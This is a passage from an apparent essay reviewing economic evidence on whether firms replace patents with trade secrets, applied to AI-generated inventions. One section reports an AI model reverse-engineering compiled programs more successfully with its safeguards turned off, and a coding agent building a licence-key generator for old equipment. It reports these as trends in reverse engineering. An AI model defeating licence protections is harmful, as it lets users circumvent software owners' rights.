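Chemistry is an even better test because copying became easier there. In 1851, competitors could rarely work out what was in a chemical product. New methods of analysis changed this, helped by the publication of the periodic table in 1869. The share of American chemical innovations with patents rose from zero in 1851 to 16% in 1893 and 18% in 1915. To separate this from a general rise in patenting, Moser (2012) compared chemicals with other industries over the same period and still found a significant shift toward patenting.

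So inventors treat patents and secrecy as alternatives, and they move towards patents when secrets become harder to keep. The secrecy argument depends on them moving back to secrecy when patents disappear, which does not automatically follow. A chemist in 1893 might have taken out a patent because rivals could now analyse his product. If he had lost that patent, he could not have gone back to the secrecy of 1851, and his product would have been in the bottom row of the table.

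Firms can also change what they invent. Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, compares countries with and without patent laws, using almost 33,000 exhibits from the world's fairs of 1851 and 1876. She finds no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of innovation, but they seem to have affected its direction. Makers of scientific instruments could protect their inventions fairly well by secrecy. In 1851, these instruments made up a quarter of the exhibits from countries without patents and at most a seventh of those from other countries. After the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, the share of Dutch innovations in food processing, another industry where secrecy worked, rose from 11% to 37%.

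Only three countries in this sample, all small, lacked patent laws, and other things changed in the Netherlands over those 25 years. But the same incentive would apply to automated R&D. A company deciding what its AI agents should work on could favour internal processes over products that customers can take apart. That would increase secrecy even if the company never switched an existing invention from a patent to a secret. The company could probably change direction faster than a Dutch manufacturer, since the same agents can often work on many different problems.

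### What firms say they do

Surveys of modern companies agree that patents are seldom the main form of protection. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 R&D managers in 130 lines of business, asking about their industry in general so that nobody had to reveal their own company's practices. In most industries, managers did not consider patents an important way to profit from an innovation. Drugs were the main exception. The sample included only publicly traded companies, so it had few startups.

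Cohen and colleagues repeated the survey in 1994, with responses from 1,478 laboratories in US manufacturing. They asked more concretely what percentage of a laboratory's recent innovations each method had effectively protected. In most industries, secrecy and lead time (reaching the market first) ranked highest and patents ranked lowest. Secrecy was often the dominant method for new processes, and it had become much more important for new products since the earlier survey.

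These percentages count every innovation equally. As Cohen and colleagues point out, patents might protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations, but that tenth could account for 90% of the total value. The surveys therefore support the view that most inventions would stay out of the patent system under any rule, but they don't show that the most valuable ones would.

The 1994 survey also explains why companies file patents they consider weak. Besides preventing copying, firms want to block rivals from patenting related inventions, have something to trade in negotiations, and avoid being sued. In telecommunications equipment and semiconductors, where one product can involve many patents, they often use patents to force rivals to negotiate. The illustrative model leaves out these benefits, so it undervalues patents. Its top row may therefore include some inventions that firms would in fact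 patent for bargaining, and that the human-inventor rule would push into secrecy.

In the German study, 74.1% of innovating firms used secrecy in 2012 and 47.8% used patents. Both figures were considerably lower in 2010, when the survey worded the question differently, so the gap between them is more reliable than the figures themselves. Small firms more often rated secrecy highly effective, while large firms rated patents higher. This is partly because of cost, as earlier research reviewed in the study found that expense was the main reason startups and small technology companies did not file for patents.

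Using a 2008 survey of American startups in software, biotechnology, medical devices and computer hardware, Levine and Sichelman found that startups sometimes used secrets instead of patents and sometimes alongside them. Startups also used secrets in ways usually associated with patents, such as licensing them to other companies.

The surveys show what firms preferred when they could choose between patents and secrecy, at least for inventions that qualified. The second premise is about what firms would do without that choice, and studies of changes in the law test this more directly. AI laboratories also differ from the manufacturers that make up much of the evidence. Their products change faster, and much of their research never leaves their own computers, which suggests that they rely even more on secrecy and lead time.

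### How AI makes secrets harder to keep

AI may make software harder to keep secret, as analytic chemistry did with dyes. Companies usually sell programs in compiled form, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read. Working out how such a program functions used to take an expert days or months. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly this has changed. On SRE-Bench, a test that gives AI models standard tools and compiled programs they have not seen before, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the tasks. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program, even though it refused some of them. With its safeguards off, it solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts.

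They also give examples from outside the laboratory. One engineer spent about a day finding the routine that checked licence keys in some old test equipment. He then gave the program to OpenAI's coding agent, which produced a working key generator in about an hour with one hint.

This means a much higher λ for anything customers can download or hold. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the software in apps and consumer products might even become too easy to work out to count as a trade secret. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) quotes an official comment on US trade secret law under which someone who uncovers a secret through long and expensive work can hold the result as a trade secret too. A rival could then learn the secret without the public learning it. Cheap reverse engineering makes that less likely, because others can soon repeat the work.

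Nineteenth-century chemists responded to easier copying by taking out patents. The owner of an AI-generated invention cannot do that, but a software company can instead protect its program by keeping it on its own servers. Customers then see what the program does but never receive the code. Mandel and colleagues expect companies to move as much software as they can into the cloud for this reason, although they think consumers and legislators may resist.

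The chance of losing a secret therefore depends partly on the firm's own choices. Suppose an AI-generated algorithm, of a kind that patent law covers, would earn $10 million a year in a program that customers install, but rivals would copy it after a year on average. Running it on the company's servers instead would cost $2 million a year but keep it secret for 20 years on average. With a patent, the company would make $56.7 million by selling the program and $53.3 million by hiding the algorithm, so it sells the program. Without a patent, selling the program is worth only $9.1 million, so the company hides the algorithm. The human-inventor rule then leads the company to keep secret an invention that seemed impossible to hide.

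Keeping an invention secret doesn't protect a firm from rivals who make the same discovery themselves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economics paper that models how AI affects research, finds that AI also helps competitors innovate and can lead firms to duplicate each other's work. If companies with similar AI systems set them similar problems, a secret might last two years on average. In the illustrative model, that secret would be worth $16.7 million, compared with $56.7 million for a patent. Firms would then want to patent many more of the inventions that the human-inventor rule forces them to keep secret.

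Two things limit this effect. First, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* points out that independent invention is harder when one company has unique access to the data behind a system. A drug company's AI might find a pattern in its own unpublished trial results that no rival's AI could find. Second, if a better training method replaces the current one every year or two, a patent that takes three years to issue is worth very little. The company would rely on secrecy and lead time whatever the law said about inventors.

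### How AI makes patents less valuable

AI also helps rivals use what patents disclose. *AI and Drug Patents* (Quinn, 2026) discusses "super-fast followers", companies that can quickly analyse a published invention, look for related drug candidates and file patents on them. *The Patent Disclosure Trap* (Quinn, 2026) warns that AI could weaken the economic basis of drug discovery even as it helps find new medicines. An AI system that reads a patent on one molecule might propose hundreds of similar molecules outside the patent's claims.

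In the model, AI that can design around patents lowers s, the share of profit that a patent owner keeps. If s fell from 0.7 to 0.4, the patent would be worth $32.2 million. The owner of the manufacturing process in the middle row, which is worth $50 million as a secret, would then keep it secret even without the human-inventor rule. The better AI becomes at designing around patents, the less of the secrecy in automated R&D is due to the rule.

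Drug molecules would still be worth patenting, since $32.2 million is well above the $9.1 million the owner could expect without protection. But companies may become more careful about what they reveal and when. The lawyers and investors who spoke to Fierce Biotech worried mainly about fast competitors in China, and they described companies waiting longer to announce their work. Farmer said he sometimes advises a client to file a cheap patent application on a drug it has decided to abandon, so that competitors follow the wrong lead.

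## What firms did when patent protection weakened

Changes in the law offer the best test of whether firms turn to secrecy when they lose patents, because economists can compare affected firms with unaffected ones. Most of the research concerns two changes in American law. In 2014, the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* made many software and business-method patents unenforceable. From 1981 onwards, most states strengthened trade secret law, which lets economists test whether firms patent less when secrets are better protected.

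### The Alice decision

Alice Corporation held patents on a computerised way of settling trades through a third party, so that neither trader risked paying and getting nothing back. In 2007, CLS Bank asked a court to declare the patents invalid. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled them invalid because settling trades through a third party is an abstract idea, and carrying it out on an ordinary computer does not turn it into an invention.

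The decision affected software patents most, though it did not single them out. Lamberova and Ananyev report in *Patent Protection and Innovative Entrepreneurship* that federal courts wholly or partly invalidated 781 patents under the new test over the next five years. In 2019 the patent office issued guidance that scaled the decision back, so researchers can observe its full effect for a period of about five years.

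Kesan and Wang (2020), in *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office*, found that examiners also issued more rejections for ineligible subject matter in software, business methods and bioinformatics, and that bioinformatics applicants had difficulty overcoming them. *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Kesan and Wang also found that monthly applications fell by 12% to 31%, depending on the field.

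Acikalin and colleagues studied how the decision affected the companies that held such patents. Courts had not ruled on most of the patents, so nobody knew which would survive. To estimate this, the researchers trained a language model on 23,734 applications that examiners had rejected because of *Alice*, together with successful applications from related technical fields. They then used it to score 642,678 patents from the 20 years before the decision by how likely each was to fail in court. About 17% scored 0.5 or higher.

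These scores are rough. The model correctly classified 80% of applications in a test where two-thirds had succeeded, so always predicting success would have been right 67% of the time.

A company's exposure to *Alice* was the total value of its patents, each weighted by its score, divided by the company's sales. The study compares more and less exposed public companies in 2011–2013 and again in 2015–2017. Its sample has 3,444 companies, of which 1,035 held affected patents and the rest competed with those that did. The ruling suits a natural experiment because companies could hardly have predicted it. The ten appeal judges who heard the case before the Supreme Court did had split evenly on part of it. The study also found no sign that exposed companies were already patenting less before 2014.

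Exposed companies patented less afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in patenting of 9.4% for large companies and 13.4% for small ones. By 2017, the decision was preventing at least an estimated 3,237 patents a year in the 20 most affected technical areas, about a tenth of the number granted in those areas in 2013.

The second figure comes from comparing the distribution of scores before and after the decision. In 2017, for example, the share of patents with scores above 0.9 was only 38% of its earlier level. This method cannot distinguish inventions that left the patent system from inventions that lawyers described differently. An applicant who rewrote a business method in more technical language would get a lower score but still publish the invention.

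Small companies fared worse than large ones. Exposed small companies spent more on R&D relative to their sales, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to replace what they had lost. Their profit margins and market values fell. Venture capital for startups in their markets roughly doubled with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, and competitors' products became more like theirs. Exposed large companies did not significantly change their R&D. Their yearly sales growth rose by 1.3 percentage points, they faced fewer patent suits, and they bought fewer other companies, perhaps because they could now use a small company's technology without buying the company.

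The growing similarity of products counts against the second premise. It suggests that rivals copied many of the inventions that had lost protection, as in the bottom row of the illustrative model, where an invention is visible and unprotected. Owners of existing patents could not prevent this through secrecy because they had already published descriptions of their inventions. Only inventions for which a company had not yet filed a patent application in 2014 could still be kept secret.

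### What nondisclosure agreements and lawsuits can show

No register of trade secrets exists, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Acikalin and colleagues measured the share of paragraphs in companies' annual reports that mention nondisclosure agreements with employees. After *Alice*, that share rose by 45.6% from its earlier level among small exposed companies, and the researchers conclude that these companies had their employees sign more of the agreements. Large companies showed no significant change. Neither group wrote significantly more about non-compete agreements, another common way to protect secrets, which stop employees from moving to a rival.

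A company can mention nondisclosure agreements more often without signing any more of them. After a ruling threatened a company's patents, its lawyers had good reason to tell investors about every other protection it had. The agreements cover customer lists and business plans as well as inventions. A company may also sign one so that it can show its technology to a partner, in which case more agreements would mean that more outsiders know the secret. The increase in mentions fits a shift towards secrecy, but it doesn't measure how many inventions companies hid.

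Risch (2022), in *From Patents to Secrets*, looked for the same shift in court records. Starting in 2010, a series of Supreme Court decisions restricted what inventors could patent, and owners of software patents began to lose cases they might previously have won. Risch examined how often plaintiffs in patent suits also claimed that the defendant had stolen a trade secret. The study's triple-difference design compares suits before and after the rulings, suits over software patents with suits over other patents, and companies that sell products or services with other plaintiffs.

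Product and service companies with software patents became 50% more likely to include a trade secret claim in their lawsuits, while other plaintiffs showed no increase. Comparing the two groups rules out some other explanations. For example, Congress created a federal right to sue over trade secrets in 2016, but that law made suits easier for every plaintiff, so it would not explain a rise in only one group. The 50% increase is relative, so if 4% of these companies' suits had included a trade secret claim before, 6% would afterwards.

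Lawsuits are an even more selective record than annual reports, because they cover only secrets that someone has allegedly stolen. Risch's sample consists of patent suits, so it omits companies that gave up on patents altogether, which is the response the second premise predicts. A plaintiff may also add a trade secret claim in case the patent fails, so a new claim could concern a secret the company has kept for ten years. Risch calls the result a "likely shift" to secrecy and acknowledges that the data leave some questions open.

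In-house lawyers gave similar accounts. Managing IP's *Alice five years on* reported that many companies were going straight to trade secrets because they could not tell what was still patentable. The lawyers said they considered secrecy for every invention and thought harder about those on the fringes of eligibility. Most inventions that the human-inventor rule threatens are also on the fringes.

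### Startups and investors after Alice

A company without a patent may struggle to raise money, and an invention that nobody funds may never be developed, leaving nothing to patent or keep secret. The evidence on funding after *Alice* is mixed.

Lamberova and Ananyev followed American startups from 2012 to 2018 and compared those that had held a software patent before the decision with those that had not. Because the two groups differ in many ways, they weighted the comparison startups so that both groups' funding followed a similar path before 2014. After the decision, startups with software patents raised about $2.6 million less a year, with a confidence interval from $0.5 million to $4.7 million. The whole effect came from later funding rounds. The researchers suggest that investors don't count on patents until then because young startups seldom have them. When they repeated the analysis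 as if the decision had come in 2012, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

Lamberova and Ananyev measure funding for startups that held software patents. The doubling of venture capital that Acikalin and colleagues found was for startups that competed with exposed public companies, whether or not the startups had patents. The two results seem to conflict, but they could both be correct if investors moved money from patent holders to new entrants that no longer had to fear the patents.

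Lamberova and Ananyev found fewer acquisitions and more stock market listings in industries that relied on software patents. Startup closures did not rise despite the drop in funding, and by one of their two methods they fell. A likely reason is that *Alice* also weakened "patent trolls", firms that make no products and collect money by threatening to sue others. Court cases seeking to have a patent declared invalid roughly doubled in the affected technical fields.

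The decision took away a company's own patents but also freed it from other people's. That freedom helped software startups survive. An AI company that lost patents under the human-inventor rule would get much less of it, because its rivals would keep their patents on anything their scientists conceived.

### When trade secret law became stronger

Stronger legal protection for secrets should also lead firms to patent less. Until the 1980s, American trade secret law consisted mainly of court decisions that varied from state to state, and some states had hardly any. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute published in 1979, gave states a common definition of a trade secret and common remedies for theft. Nearly all of them adopted it, five in 1981 and Massachusetts only in 2018. Researchers can therefore compare states that had just adopted the law with states that had not yet adopted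 it.

Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, used this to test whether the law affected process inventions more than product inventions. They measured the strength of each state's law with the economist Ivan Png's index, which runs from 0 to 1. A state scores higher if, for example, its law protects secrets that the owner is not using or lets courts award larger punitive damages. Adoption raised the index by 0.42 on average.

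The study covers 1.45 million patents with filing dates from 1976 to 2008. To know which state's law applied, the researchers kept only patents whose American inventors and owners were all in one state. They sorted the patents by the wording of their independent claims, meaning those that do not refer back to another claim. A process claim lists steps, such as heating a mixture and then filtering it, while a product claim lists parts. A patent counts as a process patent if at least one independent claim describes a process or defines a product by how it is made. Almost half the patents in the sample are process patents by this definition, and the rest are product patents.

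After an average adoption of the law, process patents fell by about 5% and product patents by about 0.6%, though the fall in product patents is too small to distinguish from zero. The illustrative model predicts this direction, because a better law against theft helps most when a rival cannot learn the secret by buying the product and taking it apart.

Several checks support the result. It barely changed when the researchers left out software patents, and it disappeared when they dated each state's law one to four years before its actual adoption. The effect on the process share of patents was largest among individuals and small firms. It was also clear in chemicals, drugs and materials, where one patent often covers a whole product, and close to zero in fields such as semiconductors and telecommunications, where firms usually combine many patents with secrets.

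The main weakness is that the researchers could not observe the secrets and had to infer them from missing patents, assuming that the law did not reduce the number of process inventions. That assumption is reasonable, since Png had earlier found that the same laws increased R&D. Because the definition of a process patent is broad, a firm could also move a patent from one group to the other by deleting the process claim and still patenting the product. Angenendt, who also studied these laws, found that firms reduced the number of claims as well as the number of patents. If a firm also removes the description of the process, a missing claim can matter as much to the public as a missing patent.

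Png (2017), in *Secrecy and Patents*, studied the same laws using 793 companies and found a much larger effect. Each company's index reflects the states where it had research facilities. After one year, an average strengthening of the law was associated with 38.6% fewer patent applications. The effect then shrank every year, to about 6% after five years, when it was no longer significant. Png suggests that the effect shrinks because companies can quickly decide to keep finished inventions secret, but need longer to develop the additional products that safer secrets make profitable, and these products eventually lead to new patents.

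The 38.6% estimate depends heavily on the method. States may have passed the law for reasons connected with patenting, so Png used only the part of its timing that could be predicted from states' adoption of three unrelated uniform laws, on the definition of death, federal liens and attempts to hide assets from creditors. A state that adopts such laws promptly is probably inclined to adopt uniform laws in general. Without this correction, the estimated fall was only about 7% and not statistically significant. The corrected estimate's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 62%. Png notes that the corrected estimate gives more weight to companies with research in states such as Illinois, which adopted several of the laws at about the same time.

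Ganglmair and Reimers found that patents of all kinds fell by only about 2.3% with an average adoption. Their sample is far larger and their estimate more precise, so the typical effect is more likely to be a few per cent than a third or more.

Even if the state laws had only a small effect, the human-inventor rule could have a large one. In the illustrative model, where the patent is worth $56.7 million, suppose a stronger law cuts the yearly risk λ of losing the secret from 0.08 to 0.07. The value of secrecy rises from $55.6 million to $58.8 million, so the firm stops patenting. A process with a λ of 0.2 is worth only $33.3 million as a secret, so the firm would still patent it under a slightly stronger law, but would keep it secret if it could not get a patent. The state laws changed the choice only for inventions that were already worth nearly as much as secrets as they were with patents,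 whereas denying patents affects every invention that firms would otherwise patent.

### A simulation of the cost and benefit of secrecy

Safer secrets can also encourage firms to invent things they otherwise would not. Ganglmair and Reimers could not measure this benefit, so they simulated it. In their model, a firm first decides whether a possible invention is worth its cost, then chooses between a patent and secrecy. Someone else may then build on the result.

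The third stage depends on how visible the invention is. Each invention gets a visibility between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.375 for processes and 0.625 for products. If the firm keeps the invention secret, the chance that others can build on it equals its visibility. If the firm patents it, the researchers set that chance at two-thirds, because a patent reveals the invention but also restricts its use. Patenting therefore raises the chance from 20% to 67% for a process with a visibility of 0.2, but lowers it from 90% to 67% for a product with a visibility of 0.9.

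In the simulation, stronger trade secret law leads firms to carry out more projects. Firms keep all of these additional projects secret, though others can sometimes still build on them. But firms also hide inventions that they would otherwise have patented. As the law gets stronger, total welfare first rises and then falls, and both the gain and the loss are larger for processes. The best level of protection is higher when R&D is expensive, because firms need more encouragement. If R&D cost nothing, any strengthening of the law would reduce welfare, since firms would have made the inventions anyway.

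The pattern of these results depends on assumptions that the researchers chose rather than measured, such as the two-thirds figure. The point about cost is more general and is relevant to automated R&D. If AI systems make inventions much cheaper to produce, society gains less from the extra inventions that secrecy encourages but loses just as much from each one that a firm hides. This would not hold where testing is the main expense, as it is with drugs.

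### Medical diagnostics

Diagnostic tests lost much of their patent protection shortly before software did. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court invalidated a patent on a diagnostic procedure. In a 2013 case against Myriad Genetics, it held that isolating a natural gene does not make it patentable. Kesan and Wang note that the Federal Circuit later rejected a patent on a prenatal test of fetal DNA because it covered a natural phenomenon.

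Critics of patents and critics of secrecy both cite Myriad. The company held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Its tests produced a large private database of gene variants and the cancers associated with them. After the ruling, other laboratories could sell BRCA tests, but without these data they found it harder to tell a patient whether a rare variant was dangerous.

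Myriad stopped sharing its variant data with the main public database in 2004, nine years before it lost the case, so it was not replacing a lost patent with a secret. The patents also helped create the secret by keeping most competitors out of American BRCA testing while Myriad collected the data. The case is better evidence that a firm can use patents and secrecy together than that losing patents leads to secrecy. It also shows that patent owners do not have to publish what they learn by using their inventions.

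Evidence from diagnostics may not apply to automated R&D. A laboratory can keep its data and interpretation software secret, but doctors and insurers will want evidence of what a test measures before they rely on it. An AI company can use an improvement to its own training process without giving anyone outside the company such evidence.

### Reports of a shift in 2025 and 2026

Several recent reports say that companies are moving to trade secrets, especially in AI. The most prominent is *Intellectual Property Litigation*, published in June 2026 by the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research. It describes trade secrets as both a complement to patents and a partial substitute for them, especially for AI systems, software, datasets and semiconductor manufacturing. According to Ritti (2026), in *US patent headwinds driving trade secret shift, foreign enforcement*, Kirti Gupta and Shane Oka,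 who wrote the report, argue that companies are changing how they protect their work and that patents have not lost value.

The claim rests on counts of lawsuits. CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026) counts 1,552 new federal trade secret cases in 2025, a record and 20% more than in 2024. Cases related to AI were up 92% from the first half of 2025. Growth over the past decade looks modest, at nearly 3% a year according to Cornerstone Research, although cases have increased sharply since 2022.

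An increase in trade secret lawsuits does not necessarily mean that firms are keeping more secrets. LexisNexis' *Tracking Trends in Trade Secret Litigation* links the record number of lawsuits to changing business practices, more frequent job changes and the 2016 federal trade secrets law. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the suits among AI companies to fierce competition for engineers and the scarcity of other legal protection for AI technology. Only the second reason concerns patents. A lawsuit over an engineer who took training code to a rival, for example, would probably have happened under any patent law.

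To explain the shift, the consultancy Cornerstone Research cites the difficulty of getting a court to ban an infringing product, the patent office's procedure for challenging granted patents, and long, expensive litigation. It too does not mention the human-inventor rule, and the problems it cites affect patents on human inventions just as much. The recent figures therefore fit a general move towards secrecy in AI, but they are not evidence that the human-inventor rule caused it.

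### How far the results carry over to AI-generated inventions

*Alice* removed a whole subject area from patenting, or at least put it in doubt, while the human-inventor rule depends on how someone arrived at an invention. After *Alice*, an examiner could recognize a business method from the claim. Because an examiner cannot tell from a claim to a molecule that an AI system came up with it, the firm can usually still get a patent by naming an employee as the inventor. The human-inventor rule is therefore less likely than *Alice* to push a given invention into secrecy.

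Other differences work in the opposite direction. Many business methods are visible to every customer, so a company that lost a patent on one had little it could keep secret. Ganglmair and Reimers left business-method patents out of their study because of this visibility. AI-generated inventions that run inside a data centre are much easier to conceal, so a firm that really could not patent them could keep them secret instead. But it might have chosen secrecy even if patents had been available, as the top row of the illustrative model suggests.

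Small firms account for most of the response in both bodies of research. After *Alice*, large companies patented less but did not write significantly more about nondisclosure agreements, and the state laws affected large applicants less than small ones. The companies with the most advanced AI systems are mostly large and well funded. If they behave like the large companies in these studies, losing some patents may do little to change how much they keep secret. A biotechnology startup that relies on one AI-designed manufacturing process is more likely to fit the second premise, and chemicals and materials are among the fields where the response to the state laws was clearest.

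The studies support a limited version of the premise. Firms treat patents and secrecy as partial substitutes, especially for processes, and Moser's work on nineteenth-century chemistry is consistent with this. But the evidence that losing patents leads to secrecy is weaker than the evidence that better secrecy leads to fewer patents. The evidence on losing patents consists mainly of paragraphs in annual reports and claims in lawsuits, and it comes from a period when people conceived practically all inventions.

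None of these studies measures the effect of the human-inventor rule. Wang (2025), in *Patentability of Synthetic Creativity*, addresses the rule directly, comparing American, British and European law on inventions that people make with machine learning. Wang argues that a country could reasonably either grant or refuse patents on these inventions, partly because a firm that invents faster with AI may already have enough of a lead over its competitors. Wang's argument is about incentives and includes no estimate of how many inventions firms have kept secret.

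The rule's effect would be difficult to measure. The courts that refused Thaler's applications did not take away patents that firms had been getting, so there is no obvious before and after to compare. Researchers also cannot tell which patents cover AI-generated inventions. A study could compare the United States with Germany, where the threshold is lower, but most valuable inventions need protection in both countries, and once a German application is published, the invention is no longer secret anywhere.

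The US patent office's change of guidance in November 2025 may offer a better test. If attorneys are right that it makes patents easier to get, companies that rely heavily on AI should start filing more applications than similar companies that do not. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so the first ones prepared under the new guidance will mostly become public from about May 2027.

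## What is lost when an invention stays secret

When a firm keeps an invention secret instead of patenting it, the public loses the patent disclosure. It may also lose whatever the inventor would have revealed elsewhere. An engineer whose employer holds a patent can describe the work at a conference, publish a paper on it or demonstrate it at a trade fair, because the patent stops the audience from copying it. The legal scholar Jason Rantanen calls this peripheral disclosure, a term that de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) adopt in *Do patents enable disclosure?*

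The argument's third premise is that secrecy deprives society of knowledge. Many legal scholars doubt that anyone learns much from patent documents. If they are right, the premise depends on peripheral disclosure, which is what inventors reveal about their work outside the patent document. Government secrecy orders suppress both kinds of disclosure, so studies of them measure the combined loss. Studies of patent libraries and of earlier patent publication come closer to measuring the value of the document alone, because inventors could still get patents and discuss their work as freely as before.

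### Secrecy orders on US patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would threaten national security. While the order lasts, the inventor gets no patent and faces up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. An order runs for a year, and the government can renew it as often as it thinks necessary. Once the government lifts the order, the office can grant and publish the patent.

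These orders help researchers because the government imposed secrecy on inventions whose inventors had applied for patents. When a firm chooses secrecy, the inventions it hides may differ from the ones it patents, so the two are hard to compare.

Researchers usually measure follow-on invention by counting the later patents that cite an earlier one. This doesn't work for a secret patent, since other inventors can't cite it until it is published. De Rassenfosse and colleagues therefore looked at the earlier patents that secret applications build on, which are public and which examiners still list.

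Suppose a company patents a radar antenna in 1980, and the government makes an improved version secret in 1985. Other engineers can still cite the 1980 patent. If they had seen the improved version, some would have developed it further, and some of their patents would also have cited the original. Unusually few citations to the 1980 patent therefore suggest that this line of research has slowed.

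The researchers found 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that the government had kept secret for a time. They dropped those with foreign owners and matched the rest with ordinary patents from the same technical class and filing year. They then matched the earlier patents that the two groups cited, requiring the same class, year and number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. This left 1,313 earlier patents cited by a secret application and 3,176 controls.

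Many of the orders were short, and a one-year order usually didn't delay publication because the office at the time published patents only when it granted them, typically about 23 months after filing. The main estimate therefore uses only orders of more than three years, which leaves 505 earlier patents and 1,244 controls.

Both groups had received an average of 2.81 citations before the orders. While the orders lasted, patents cited by a secret application gained another 2.33 citations and the controls gained 3.72. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers put the shortfall at 41% of the average for both groups together. It is about 36% of the average for the controls alone, and a statistical model designed for counts gives 29%. A fall of 30% to 40% is a reasonable summary.

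The gap kept growing after the government lifted the orders. Over the next five years, the affected patents gained 1.34 citations and the controls gained 2.51. The researchers describe this as a "lost generation" of inventions.

Several checks support the result. Orders of less than a year should have had no effect, and the researchers detected none. When they counted patents with similar text instead of citations, they still found about 24% fewer during the orders. Defence companies that kept inventing but stopped filing patents are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because citations fell even more sharply among companies without defence research contracts.

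The effect is still surprisingly large for the removal of a single invention. The government hides an invention because its subject is sensitive, so other inventions on the same subject may have been secret too. The researchers cannot observe inventions that nobody filed, so some of the missing research may have taken place unobserved.

They also cannot separate the loss of the document from the loss of peripheral disclosure, but they did compare nearby companies with distant ones. Engineers who work near an inventor often know the same people and work on similar problems, so the patent document should matter more to those far away. Citations fell clearly among companies more than 500 km away, while the fall among closer ones was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the document matters, because the estimate for nearby companies is very imprecise. Within 100 km, the standard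 error is so large that the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of about a quarter.

Like an inventor under a secrecy order, the owner of a hidden AI-generated invention has neither a patent nor a publication. A patent can inform follow-on invention, but it can also discourage it, because others may need permission to use the patented part. The fall in citations suggests that the loss of information had a larger effect than the removal of this barrier.

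But a trade secret conceals less than a secrecy order, because its owner can sell products that reveal part of it or license it to a partner. It may also last much longer than the orders in the matched sample, which averaged 3.7 years. The 41% figure could therefore be too high or too low for voluntary secrecy, and the researchers warn against applying it directly.

### Secrecy in the Second World War

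The US government used secrecy orders most heavily during the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports that the patent office issued more than 11,000 of them from July 1940, on about one in 25 applications. They covered subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. In the peak year, the office made 61% of radar applications secret. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the remaining orders, with nuclear technology the main exception.

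Gross compared secret patents from different years of the war, because a secrecy order on an application from 1940 could last five years, while an order on one from 1945 usually ended within months. Comparing secret patents with public ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year.

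Secret patents filed in 1945 by companies outside the government's wartime research programme were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after allowing for trends among other patents. Patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such pattern. The difference came from citations by inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, so later inventors do not seem to have lost the ideas permanently.

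Gross found no effect on the patents of companies inside the research programme, possibly because these companies could get permission to share secret inventions with suppliers and other trusted firms. If so, sharing in confidence prevents some of the loss, and firms that license their trade secrets may harm follow-on invention less than the secrecy orders did.

The orders also affected what companies patented after the war. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a company's wartime applications in a field that were made secret, the company was 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950, and still about 2.5 points less likely in 1956–1960. Small companies and those without government research contracts reacted most strongly.

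Patent records can't show whether these companies stopped inventing in the field or only stopped filing for patents. Gross leans towards the view that they invented less, because small companies reacted most, whereas Png had found that changes in trade secret law affected the patenting of large companies more. But Ganglmair and Reimers found the largest shift away from process patents among individuals and small firms, so we can't infer from company size which happened. The companies' response supports the second premise if they kept inventing in secret, but if they gave up the research, the losses from secrecy include inventions that nobody made.

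Gross also tested whether the orders kept technology out of public view by tracing words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Gross gives "radar" and "penicillin" as examples of words from secret patents. Until 1945, the use of such words in books and in the text of other patents grew no faster than the use of new words from public patents, but it then jumped and stayed higher. Chemical terms from secret patents were almost absent from Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, while about 10% of terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared there. By the 1949 catalogue, there was no significant difference between the two groups.

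Wartime classification rules would have kept some of these words out of print even without the orders. The study also does not establish how much invention the country lost overall. The most affected fields grew quickly before and after the war, and Gross thinks the total effect may have been limited.

### Patent libraries

Before the internet, an inventor outside Washington who wanted to search the full patent collection had to visit one of a few designated libraries. Between 1975 and 1997, the patent office expanded the network until every state had at least one such library. Patents gave their owners the same rights everywhere, so a new library changed only how easily local people could read them.

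In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) compared the areas around 45 new patent libraries with the areas around 267 other libraries that held government documents. In the five years after a patent library opened, inventors within 15 miles filed about 18% more patents than expected from the comparison areas, or 3.2 more a year per 100,000 residents. Estimates using other comparison groups ranged from 8% to 20%. The 18% estimate is imprecise; its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 34%. The researchers found no significant effect beyond 15 miles.

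The new patents mostly contained words that were new to the area but already used by inventors elsewhere in the country. This suggests that local inventors were picking up ideas from outside. The increase was largest in chemistry, where earlier surveys had found that patents contain specific, useful information.

Libraries had to apply to join the network, so some may have joined because they expected local invention to grow. However, a comparison of each new library with others that joined later still showed an increase of about 13%. Visitors may also have learned what kinds of invention qualify for a patent and filed more without inventing more. The average patent did not receive fewer citations afterwards, which makes a flood of trivial filings less likely but does not rule out this explanation.

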